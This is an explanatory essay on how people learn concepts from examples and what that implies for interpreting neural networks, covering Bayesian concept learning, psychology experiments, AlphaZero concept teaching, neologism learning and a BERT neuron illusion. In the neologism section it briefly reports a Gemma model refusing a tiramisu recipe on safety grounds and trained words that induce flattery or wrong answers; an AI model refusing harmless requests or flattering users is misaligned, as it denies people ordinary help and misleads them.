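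There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, and 50 even numbers up to 100. A single example, 16, has a probability of 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers", so it favours the powers by about 8 to 1. With four examples, the ratio is

$$\frac{(1/6)^4}{(1/50)^4} = \left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800$$

*Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006) describes this as avoiding a suspicious coincidence. If the program accepted all even numbers, four chosen at random would be unlikely to all be powers of two.

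To judge a new number, the player adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. Suppose the only hypotheses are "even numbers" and "powers of two", and they start out equally probable. The number 10 is even but isn't a power of two, so the probability that the program accepts it equals the probability of "even numbers". This probability is about 11% after the player sees 16, and 0.02% after all four examples. This is why people's judgments change from vague to nearly all-or-none.

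The size principle alone would favor "powers of two except 32", which is smaller still. It has five members instead of six, so its likelihood is about twice that of "powers of two" ($(6/5)^4 \approx 2.07$). According to Murphy, people find it unnatural and give it a much lower prior. If its prior were a hundredth as large, "powers of two" would still be about 48 times as probable.

Tenenbaum's full model had 5,083 hypotheses, including mathematical properties and every interval of consecutive numbers. It accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and one that picked the smallest hypothesis that fitted the examples accounted for 47%. He found the same pattern when he used photographs to teach people invented words. People who saw three dalmatians called "blickets" took the word to mean dalmatians, while those who saw three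 different kinds of dog took it to mean dogs.

In both tasks, people already knew the concept and learned from the examples that it was the one someone had in mind. Under the formula, a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the examples are, so examples can't teach it. Murphy writes that a child and a mathematics professor can be described as having the same hypotheses, with the child's prior for the advanced ones set to zero. A child who has never met powers of two may see 16, 8, 2 and 64 and settle on even numbers. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued on similar grounds that nobody can learn a truly new concept by testing hypotheses, because they would need the concept to state the hypothesis. The limit is less severe for a learner who builds hypotheses from simpler parts. A child who can double a number could arrive at "start with 2 and keep doubling" without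 having met the rule before.

### How the examples were chosen

The 4,800-to-1 ratio assumes that the four numbers were drawn at random from the concept, which Murphy calls strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks numbers at random from the whole range and the program only labels them. Four powers of two in a row are then a coincidence and give no evidence about the size of the concept. Every hypothesis that fits the examples has the same likelihood, so the ratio falls to 1 to 1. If the player considers only powers of two, even numbers and all numbers below 100, and gives them equal priors, the probability that 87 belongs to the concept stays at one third no matter how many powers of two appear.

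Top-activating examples may not show whether a channel responds to a whole category or only to part of it. Suppose a corpus contains ten breeds of floppy-eared dog in equal numbers, and a channel is active for all of them but slightly more for spaniels. Four active images drawn at random would all be spaniels only once in 10,000 times, so seeing four spaniels would be strong evidence that the channel responds to spaniels alone. But the four top-activating images would be spaniels whether the channel responded to all ten breeds or only to spaniels.

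People used to learning from fair samples will probably find the narrow reading obvious. An inspector who wants to apply the size principle should instead draw images at random from all those that activate the channel above a chosen threshold. This sample then represents the active inputs in the corpus, but not inputs missing from it.

### Knowing the topic first

In the Bayesian account, the prior represents everything a person knows beforehand. Psychologists have studied the influence of such knowledge directly, mostly with texts. In 1972, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played people a recording of a deliberately vague passage. The passage began "The procedure is actually quite simple" and described arranging things into groups without saying what the things were. According to InThinking's student summary, *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, 18 of the 52 participants learned before listening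 that the passage was about washing clothes, 17 learned it afterwards, and 17 never did. All participants then wrote down what they remembered, and two judges scored the answers against a list of 18 ideas.

People who knew the topic beforehand recalled about twice as many ideas as either of the other groups. Learning it afterwards didn't help. All three groups presumably knew how to wash clothes, so the difference came from whether they had that knowledge in mind while they listened.

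Nailib's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension Bransford & Johnson's Study* (2024) summarises a companion experiment that used an obscure passage about a man serenading a woman in a tall building through a loudspeaker held up by balloons. People who first saw a picture of the scene recalled 8.0 of 14 ideas on average, compared with 3.6 for those who saw it afterwards. Another group first saw a picture of the same objects in a different arrangement, and recalled only 4.0. They had seen every object, but they needed to know how the objects fitted together. Similarly, an inspector may recognise everything in a set of photographs and still need to know how it fits together.

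In 1960, David Ausubel proposed that teachers could give students a framework for understanding new material. His advance organisers were short introductions, more general than the lesson, that gave students something to connect the details to. In his experiment, students who first read about metals and alloys in general later answered more questions correctly about a passage on steel than students who first read some history.

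The timing of an organiser affects what people learn as well as how much. Mayer and Bromage (1980), in *Difference recall protocols for technical texts due to advance organizers*, had 108 undergraduates read about an unfamiliar programming language, with an organiser either before or after the text. Those who had it first remembered more of the concepts and drew more inferences that went beyond the text, while those who had it afterwards remembered more technical details. People need to draw such inferences to predict what a model will do with a new input.

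None of these participants was studying a model, so any advice to inspectors is an extrapolation. It would be reasonable to tell inspectors what task a network performs, and what the surrounding units seem to do, before they see the examples. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) similarly recommends fitting explanations of AI to what the recipient already knows, but it is a position paper that draws on general research on learning.

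A framework can also make a vague text seem clear even when other frameworks fit it too. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Anderson and colleagues, physical education students tended to read an ambiguous passage as a description of a wrestling match, while music students tended to read it as a prison break. Similarly, an inspector who is told to expect dogs may see them in examples that also fit other descriptions.

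### Analogies and comparisons

Even people with the right idea in mind may not think to apply it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980) showed this with a medical puzzle. A doctor has rays that can destroy a tumour, but at full strength they would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of people find it without help. Some participants first read a story about a general who couldn't send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he divided it into small groups that converged there. About 30% of them solved the puzzle. When the experimenters said the story might help, about 75% did.

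Most readers could use the story, but fewer than half of them did so without being prompted. The same may be true of the people who inspected the network that classified malware. They already understood grammar, but had difficulty thinking of it.

Rays and soldiers look nothing alike, but the two examples share a relation in which several weak forces converge on one point. Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy describes an analogy as a mapping of such relations from a familiar domain to a less familiar one. She and others have found that people notice shared relations more easily when they compare two examples. Gick and Holyoak reported in 1983 that people who had compared two convergence stories were more likely to solve the puzzle than those who had read only one.

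An experiment by Gentner and Laura Namy (1999) is closer to an inspector's task. They showed four-year-olds an apple with an invented name and asked for another thing with that name. The children tended to choose a balloon, which looks like an apple, over a banana, which is also a fruit. Children who saw an apple and a pear together chose the banana more often, even though a pear also looks like a balloon. Comparing the two fruits apparently helped them notice something less visible than the shared shape. An inspector might likewise learn more from comparing two top-activating images than from looking at each in turn, but these experiments didn't test that, since they used children with fruit and adults with stories.

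Researchers have tested analogies directly on people who work with an AI system, with disappointing results. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) wanted to help people who lack the expertise to follow a medical explanation. In one of their examples, a model diagnoses prostate cancer because a tissue sample contains "cribriform and fused glands". The analogy compares this to recognising a unicorn by its horn. They collected 600 such analogies from 100 online workers and had experts rate them. Analogies that scored well on the researchers' measures of quality also tended to seem more helpful.

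They then asked 280 people without medical training to detect skin cancer with the help of an imperfect AI system, under five conditions with different kinds of explanation. The analogies didn't improve people's understanding of the system or significantly help them follow its advice when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In some cases, the analogies may have made people worse at this. People did somewhat better with only the medical part of the explanation, though it also led some of them to rely on the system too much. In written comments, many participants still saw value in good analogies.

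This is the most direct evidence here about analogies and AI, and it should make designers doubt that a familiar comparison helps just because people like it. But the unicorn's horn only conveys how strong a sign the glands are, not whether they are present or whether the model has made a mistake this time. He and colleagues tested prewritten analogies as decision aids, so their result doesn't show whether inspectors would benefit from comparing examples themselves to find out what a unit responds to.

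### Explaining what the examples share

An inspector who writes down a reading is explaining why a set of examples belongs together. Williams and Lombrozo (2013), in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, tested how explaining affects what people find. They gave 407 students two minutes to look at pictures of eight robots, four of each of two types. Two patterns separated the types perfectly: one type had pointed feet and a shorter left antenna, and the other had flat feet and a shorter right antenna.

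Half the conditions gave the two types of robot meaningless names, "Glorp" and "Drent". The others called them "Outdoor" and "Indoor", which gave students a reason to pay attention to feet, since pointed feet might suit rough ground. Some students had to explain why each robot might belong to its type, while others studied the pictures without explaining. Everyone then classified new robots, some of which had the feet of one type and the antennae of the other. The table shows what students based their classifications on.

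| Basis for classifying | Meaningless names, study only | Meaningless names, explain | Informative names, study only | Informative names, explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet | 36% | 32% | 30% | 61% |
| Antennae | 21% | 60% | 16% | 30% |
| Similarity to a robot already seen | 42% | 7% | 50% | 7% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

The informative names made little difference to students who only studied the robots. Among students who explained, the names doubled the use of feet and halved the use of antennae. Explaining seems to have prompted people to consult what they knew, and to look for a rule instead of relying on overall resemblance. Effort alone doesn't account for this. In a second experiment, with 554 people online, the comparison group had to write down their thoughts. They wrote about as much as the explainers but were less likely to discover the pattern in the feet when the names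 were informative.

Explaining also had a drawback. It made students more likely to find one pattern but no more likely to find both, and those who found one were less likely to have found the other than students who hadn't explained. If the same happens when people inspect neurons, the problem will be worst for polysemantic neurons. Someone who has explained a neuron's top images as "cars" may stop looking before noticing that some of them show cats.

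In a third experiment, Williams and Lombrozo covered the relevant feature on two of the eight robots, so that the pattern suggested by the names was visible on only six, while the other pattern was visible on all eight. Most of the 543 participants noticed the difference, but those who explained with informative names still relied on the partly hidden pattern more than any other group did. Their prior knowledge outweighed the difference in evidence. Relying on prior knowledge is sensible if the names are a good guide to how robots work, but a network might not use the distinction that a person finds meaningful. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty warn that explanations can hinder learning when people meet misleading regularities, and models often rely on accidental patterns in their training data.

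### Which property is the example an example of?

One objection to teaching by example is that even an inspector who has every relevant concept can't tell from a photograph alone which of its properties it is supposed to illustrate. Any photograph, like the picture of the drooping ear, has indefinitely many properties, including whether its number of brown pixels is even.

More photographs rule out the properties that they don't all share, and a sensible prior rules out odd ones such as the number of brown pixels. But many ordinary properties may remain, especially if the photographs came from a narrow search.

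In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that an example works by referring to only some of its many features. A paint company's sample card has a size and a shape, but people who know how such cards work look only at the colour. The viewer has to work out which features count and how widely they apply, for instance whether every tin has that colour or just one batch. The presenter can help by choosing a typical case, leaving out distractions or setting the example beside a revealing contrast.

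For explanations of image classifiers, this gives a distinction between samples and exemplars. A sample happens to have the relevant features among many others, while an exemplar is one that someone has chosen or designed to make those features stand out. If you want to learn why birdwatchers call a bird a robin, a photograph of an unusual robin among several other birds is a sample. The drawing in a field guide is an exemplar, because the artist has drawn a typical robin, emphasised its red breast and face, and left out other details. The distinction answers the objection because it makes the presenter responsible for choosing the property, so the viewer no longer has to guess.

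Top-activating photographs are samples in this sense. Replacing them with exemplars would require knowing what to emphasise. The field guide's artist already knew what distinguishes a robin, but nobody has that knowledge about an uninterpreted channel. Exemplars are therefore better for communicating a finding than for making one, and an exemplar based on a mistaken interpretation will clearly convey the mistake.

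Contrasting examples partly avoid this problem. An inspector with no theory of the channel can still search for two images that look nearly the same but give it very different values. Any difference between the images is a candidate for what the channel responds to, just as seeing a robin beside a red-breasted flycatcher draws attention to what separates the species.

### Interpretability as a change in performance

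Given all the ways in which people can feel that they have learned from an example, it helps to have a measure that doesn't depend on the feeling. Dhurandhar and colleagues define interpretability by its effect on whoever receives the information. They call the recipient the target model, which may be a person or a simple algorithm. Let $e_{M_T}$ be the recipient's expected error on a task beforehand, and $e_{M_T'}$ the expected error afterwards. A procedure for conveying information is $\delta$-interpretable if

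$$e_{M_T'} \le \delta \cdot e_{M_T}$$

The closer $\delta$ can be to 0, the more useful the procedure. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a teacher whom a parent judges by testing the student before and after the lesson. If the student gets worse, $\delta$ is greater than 1. For example, $\delta$ is 1.5 if a misleading explanation raises the student's error from 20% to 30%. They describe such a teacher as "interpretable but bad", because the student did learn something from the lesson.

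The measure puts some of the earlier experiments on a common scale. In Borowski and colleagues' two-choice task, real photographs reduced people's error from about 50% to 8%, so $\delta$ was about 0.16, while synthetic images reduced it to 18%, for a $\delta$ of about 0.36. In the later test with partly covered photographs, synthetic images reduced the error only from 40% to 33%, for a $\delta$ of about 0.83. The same kind of picture can be quite informative for one task and of little use for another, so any claim that examples make a unit interpretable should specify the task.

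Dhurandhar and colleagues require the recipient to stay within the same hypothesis class, the set of rules it could have used before. A linear model, for instance, may change its weights but may not become a neural network. For a person, the class might be all the rules they can build from their present concepts. The definition would then cover learning new facts and combining those concepts in new ways, but not acquiring a new concept, however much that improved the person's performance.

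What counts as good performance also matters. Dhurandhar and colleagues allow it to mean agreement with what people already believe. An explanation of how a model classifies book reviews, for example, could score well by picking out the positive and negative phrases that people expect. This may be a reasonable test of whether users will trust a model, but it can't detect new information. An explanation of the malware classifier that pointed to grammatical comments would have scored badly on this test, because nobody expected them.

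Some tasks have an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. Dhurandhar and colleagues report a case in which a semiconductor engineer studied a list of rules learned from manufacturing data and used it to improve his process, which they measured by the yield of usable wafers. He had clearly learned something new from terms he already understood. But he had learned about making chips, and to claim to understand the model itself, an inspector would have to show a similar improvement in predicting what the model does.

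## Concepts the inspector does not yet have

The semiconductor engineer and the people who studied the malware classifier could use familiar words to state what they had learned. A model may also rely on a concept that people have no word for. People would learn the most from examples in that case, though examples also seem least likely to work there.

### Learnable concepts and alien ones

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes the set $C_M$ of concepts that a model uses from the set $C_H$ of concepts that its human interpreter understands. Some concepts in $C_M \setminus C_H$, which the model uses but the interpreter does not yet understand, may become understandable with effort or a good explanation. The paper calls a concept alien if all such attempts to translate it fail.

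The paper conjectures that few or no alien concepts are vital to the behaviour of intelligent neural networks. The strong form of this conjecture, which the paper calls the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that people could understand everything important about such a system's behaviour, given enough time and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they could understand most of the important behaviour. The paper doesn't argue for either form or specify which kinds of intelligence the principle covers.

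It does offer an analogy with general-purpose computers, which can run any other computer's programs if they have enough time and memory. Explanation might be universal in a similar way. But a person can run a program without understanding it. With enough paper, someone could calculate every activation in GoogLeNet by hand and still not know what its channels detect.

Chess programs provide some evidence both for and against the idea that networks learn concepts people lack. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations, although it never saw a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. This suggests that the game itself favours certain concepts, whoever is learning it. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment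 through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper layers, which they describe as drifting toward "alien representations". The drop shows that the human concepts fade, but it doesn't show that incomprehensible ones replace them, because a layer near the output may simply discard information that the network no longer needs.

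Both studies were limited to concepts that people already had, so we can't use them to estimate how many others there are. Barez and colleagues say that researchers have still done little to identify concepts that matter to a model but don't match human categories. Successfully teaching someone such a concept would show that people can learn that particular one, but a failure would be less informative, because better examples might have worked.

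### Searching AlphaZero for new ideas

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four of the world's best chess players. To do so, they first had to find concepts without knowing what to look for.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It prefers one continuation and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept lies behind the preference, and represented it as a vector $v$ in one layer's latent space. If $z_t^+$ is the layer's activation vector at step $t$ of the preferred continuation and $z_t^-$ is the one at the same step of a rejected continuation, they look for

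$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

The quantity $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Minimising it pushes most entries to zero, which is meant to remove everything irrelevant to the concept.

A vector of zeros would satisfy these constraints, so this example also requires the preferred continuation to win by at least 1. In a two-dimensional latent space, let the differences $z_t^+ - z_t^-$ at two steps be $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. The solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$. It puts weight only on the first coordinate, which favours the preferred continuation at both steps, while the second favours it at only one.

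Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. They also compared the preferred continuation with alternatives that branched off at later moves, to make an accidental solution less likely.

Researchers studying AlphaZero looked for new concepts where they seemed most likely to be found. They chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the better version had presumably learned something late in training. They also chose layers in which AlphaZero's games varied in more ways than human games did. In one of these layers, 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while the same number from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. The raw descriptions of the boards showed no such excess (728 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the grandmasters').

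### Teachable and new

Many of the resulting vectors would represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues first kept those that they could teach to another AI system. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred continuation scores higher on the vector than a rejected one at every step. They taught an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the test positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on prototypes it hadn't seen.

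Another student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, since any lesson from a stronger player might help. The student trained on prototypes improved faster on new examples of the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

They then tested for novelty by rebuilding each remaining vector from two sets of directions, $u_i^h$ from human games and $u_i^a$ from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

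$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2$$

They kept a vector only if the score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original vectors would survive both filters.

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the vector better than the sampled human games do. It doesn't rule out that someone has already had the idea, because players may know ideas they rarely get to use. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test partly because any description in words would make a concept sound like existing ones.

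### Four grandmasters

The four participants had all won world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, which differed between players. In the first phase, they solved about four puzzles per concept, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. In the second phase, which was not scored, the players saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations and commented on them. In the third phase, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, and they never named a concept or told the players which puzzles belonged together.

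| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. All four improved, but that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very poor explanation. Their other figures imply more uncertainty. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Given that pattern, whole-number changes totalling 11 must have a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The gain is then less than three times its standard error, rather than seven. It is still probably real, but one or two lucky puzzles matter more than the published standard error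 implies.

Even a real gain might not come from learning these particular concepts. Schut acknowledges in her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), that the study had no baseline on a concept the players hadn't studied. The players may have learned something more general, such as distrusting the natural move and looking for the kind of move an engine would play. Practice at this unusual kind of puzzle could have had the same effect.

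Schut replies that these players already work extensively with chess engines, and that learning to think more like one would be valuable anyway. The first point makes a large general effect less likely but doesn't show how large it is. The second is true, but in making it Schut concedes that the players may not have learned the concepts. The experiment with AI students gives some reason for concern, because students trained on one concept's prototypes also improved on random positions.

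Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could also have tested each one on puzzles for concepts that another had studied. If scores had risen from 25% to 47% on the concepts a player had studied and from 25% to 40% on the others, only 7 points of the 22-point gain would have been specific to the concepts studied. There wasn't enough time for this test because the puzzles took a long time to analyze.

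The scores may also understate how much the players learned. In the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong.

### What the players may have learned

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster called the provocation "clever". This player solved none of four puzzles on the concept before studying the concept, and two of four afterwards.

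Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. Chess players already know these ideas, so the grandmaster may have learned a new combination of old concepts. They also suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats an idea as relevant. It often prioritizes space and active pieces over material or the king's safety, which human players learn to protect early. If that is the main difference, the examples may have changed the players' priors instead of giving them a new concept.

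Schut described the new concepts by linking them to ones that people had already labelled. She compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent, through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". She linked two concepts if the presence of one in a position helped to predict the other. The concept in the bishop puzzle was strongly linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. In a check on two concepts, an AI student that had learned one of them improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones. The links are informative, but the full graph contains 29% of all possible links, so they are not selective.

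### Giving the model a new word

Schut and colleagues had to teach their concepts without names. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) first create a name and then ask the model what it means.

A language model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, before doing anything else. Neologism learning adds a new word $c$ to the vocabulary with its own embedding $E_c$. The researchers attach a request such as "Give me a $c$ answer" to ordinary questions $x$. They pair each question with a response $y^{(c)}$ that shows the concept and a response $y^{(r)}$ that is typical of the model. Training then adjusts only the new embedding:

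$$\min_{E_c} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y^{(c)}, y^{(r)})\big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the response that shows the concept, both in absolute terms and relative to the other response. Training changes only the word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. The embedding is also a latent quantity that nobody can read. An inspector normally starts with a vector and looks for examples, but here the examples determine the vector.

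The main experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, with 2,100 training examples for each of seven concepts. The researchers measured how far each new word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. For instance, the model's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples of single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, which brings the average down to about two sentences.

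They then asked the model for synonyms of each new word and asked it a series of open questions about the word's meaning. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarised its answers as a description. The researchers then replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or the description and measured the effect on the same scale, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
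|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions are impressive because the training examples showed the behaviour without describing it. For the word trained on wrong answers, Gemma generated a description of incomplete or meaningless replies that were "like a digital shrug".

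But a description can score well without being accurate. The description for wrong answers also included instructions to give a randomly chosen word or a string of characters, to misspell things and perhaps to refuse. Such replies would count as wrong too, which may be why the description scored higher than the new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also suspect that Gemini sometimes inferred a concept from how Gemma wrote its answers. For example, Gemini could detect frequent uses of "like" even if Gemma's answers never mentioned them. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description produces the measured behaviour but, like a natural language autoencoder's score, it doesn't show that every sentence in the description is true.

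### Synonyms only for machines

In an early experiment, researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word trained on single-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". This looked like a failure, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma replied, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

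Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they produce similar behaviour in the model even though their meanings seem unrelated to a human reader. In another case, asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced a quarter as much flattery as the training examples contained.

An odd request might shorten answers whatever noun it contains. The synonyms for single-sentence answers partly test this. Asking for "a record answer" had no effect, while "a text answer" closed 60% of the gap, so the choice of noun matters. Most synonyms had weak effects, though. The one the model gave most often closed only 25% of the gap on average, and "detailed" made answers slightly shorter when it should have made them longer. The researchers also decided which words were odd, and some people might think it natural that a "lack" answer leaves things out.

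A machine-only synonym can be a misleading example even when the model responds to it as it does to the new word. An inspector who saw only "lack" might conclude that the new word stood for missing information, and would still be wrong after the model's behaviour confirmed that "lack" was a good synonym.

### Concepts that are harder to see

People chose the seven concepts in the table, so the model was describing ideas that people already had. An earlier experiment came closer to a machine concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) had a Gemma model rate its own answers out of 5, then trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-rated answers. When they later requested answers that were "extremely" the new word, the average rating was 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe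 in the negative form, the model refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often the answers it rated lowest, so the word helped the researchers learn something about the model's standards.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also trained a new word on answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. That definition is easy to understand, but few people could tell which of two answers fits it. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead. They trained it together with words for short answers and for answers containing numbers. The model followed requests combining all three only moderately well, scoring 0.48 out of 1 on a combined measure, against 0.39 with examples in the prompt.

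The model could now produce "likely" answers on request, but this didn't teach anyone to recognise them. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, acknowledges that nobody has established when models can describe what they have learned. Their descriptions may be worse when a concept isn't closely tied to particular words, which is when an inspector would most need one.

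### Do people need new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that researchers need new words for models' concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match, so using an existing word for a model's concept hides the difference. In 2017, for example, OpenAI used the name "sentiment neuron" for a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new label would remind researchers that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't discovered. New words can also be combined with other words, as "house" is in "houseboat".

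Some critics expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models improve. Researchers who propose new words for machine concepts reply that the gap may have narrowed while models were catching up with people, but that superhuman systems will widen it again. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and these researchers say people still don't understand the general concept behind it. Other critics think a complete map of a model's circuits would make new words unnecessary. The researchers answer that biologists have mapped every neural connection in a small worm, but the map hasn't given them an understanding of how its nervous system works.

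The objection that existing words are enough is harder to answer. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at length, but reply that such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. New words are then a convenience, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title. The later experiments fit the weaker claim, since ordinary descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words on average. But those experiments used simple concepts, so they don't test the stronger claim.

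Someone can also use a new word, such as the one for "likely" answers, without knowing what the things it names have in common. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it, and say that a successful word must name something just beyond what people already understand. The protection against bias may not last either, because a model asked to explain a new word uses existing words to do so.

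### Examples for the person, words for the model

The two methods differ in who learns. AlphaZero stayed the same while the grandmasters studied, and their scores measured what they had learned. In neologism learning, the model learns a new word, and the result is usually measured by how the model behaves when someone uses that word, so the model could score perfectly even if the inspector had learned nothing.

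Teaching people by example takes a lot of work and depends on finding students who are almost ready for the concept, which is why Schut and colleagues recruited chess champions. Creating a new word takes only a set of examples and some computing time, and anyone can then type it into a prompt. But someone must first find examples that share the concept. Schut and colleagues found them for AlphaZero by searching for concept vectors. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues mostly generated examples of concepts they had chosen in advance.

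Researchers could combine the methods by using a new word to produce teaching material. For example, a model could use the word for "likely" answers to write pairs of answers to the same question, one with the property and one without. It could produce as many pairs as inspectors wanted, and such close contrasts help people notice what matters. Inspectors would study these pairs while a control group studied pairs made with an unrelated word, and both groups would then try to pick out the "likely" answer in new pairs. If the inspectors did better than the control group, they would have learned to recognise something they couldn't see before, whether or not they could describe it.

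## How consistent examples support a false reading

Every method described so far relies on someone noticing what a set of examples has in common. That step can fail even when the examples are accurate and clearly resemble one another.

### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem while trying to interpret BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They passed 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and kept the 768-coordinate final-layer vector for each. Then they ranked the sentences by one coordinate, neuron 221.

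The top sentences from Quora questions were about what songs mean. Those from Wikipedia opened with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Those from novels described someone taking out an object, as in "Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat". The model was the same each time. Anyone who had looked at only one corpus would have formed a clear reading that the other corpora contradicted.

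The researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences to find out how common this was. Each set contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction, or a random selection. Annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating. Two people judged each set, and a pattern counted only if it covered at least three of the ten sentences.

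| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number judged | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

These groups are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 5–31% for random sentences. Top-activating sentences therefore share patterns more often than random ones, but there is no sign that they do so more often for neurons than for random directions.

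People who inspect neurons often treat a clear pattern in a neuron's examples as evidence that the model uses the neuron for something in particular. But random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so a pattern alone is poor evidence. This result is less surprising if the layer's axes are arbitrary, because a neuron is then just one more direction. Each neuron also had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora, which counts more directly against these readings.

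### Why a random direction has a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the false reading to the corpora, the geometry of BERT's latent space and the annotators. Sentences from different corpora occupy largely separate regions of the space, and a simple linear classifier can usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together.

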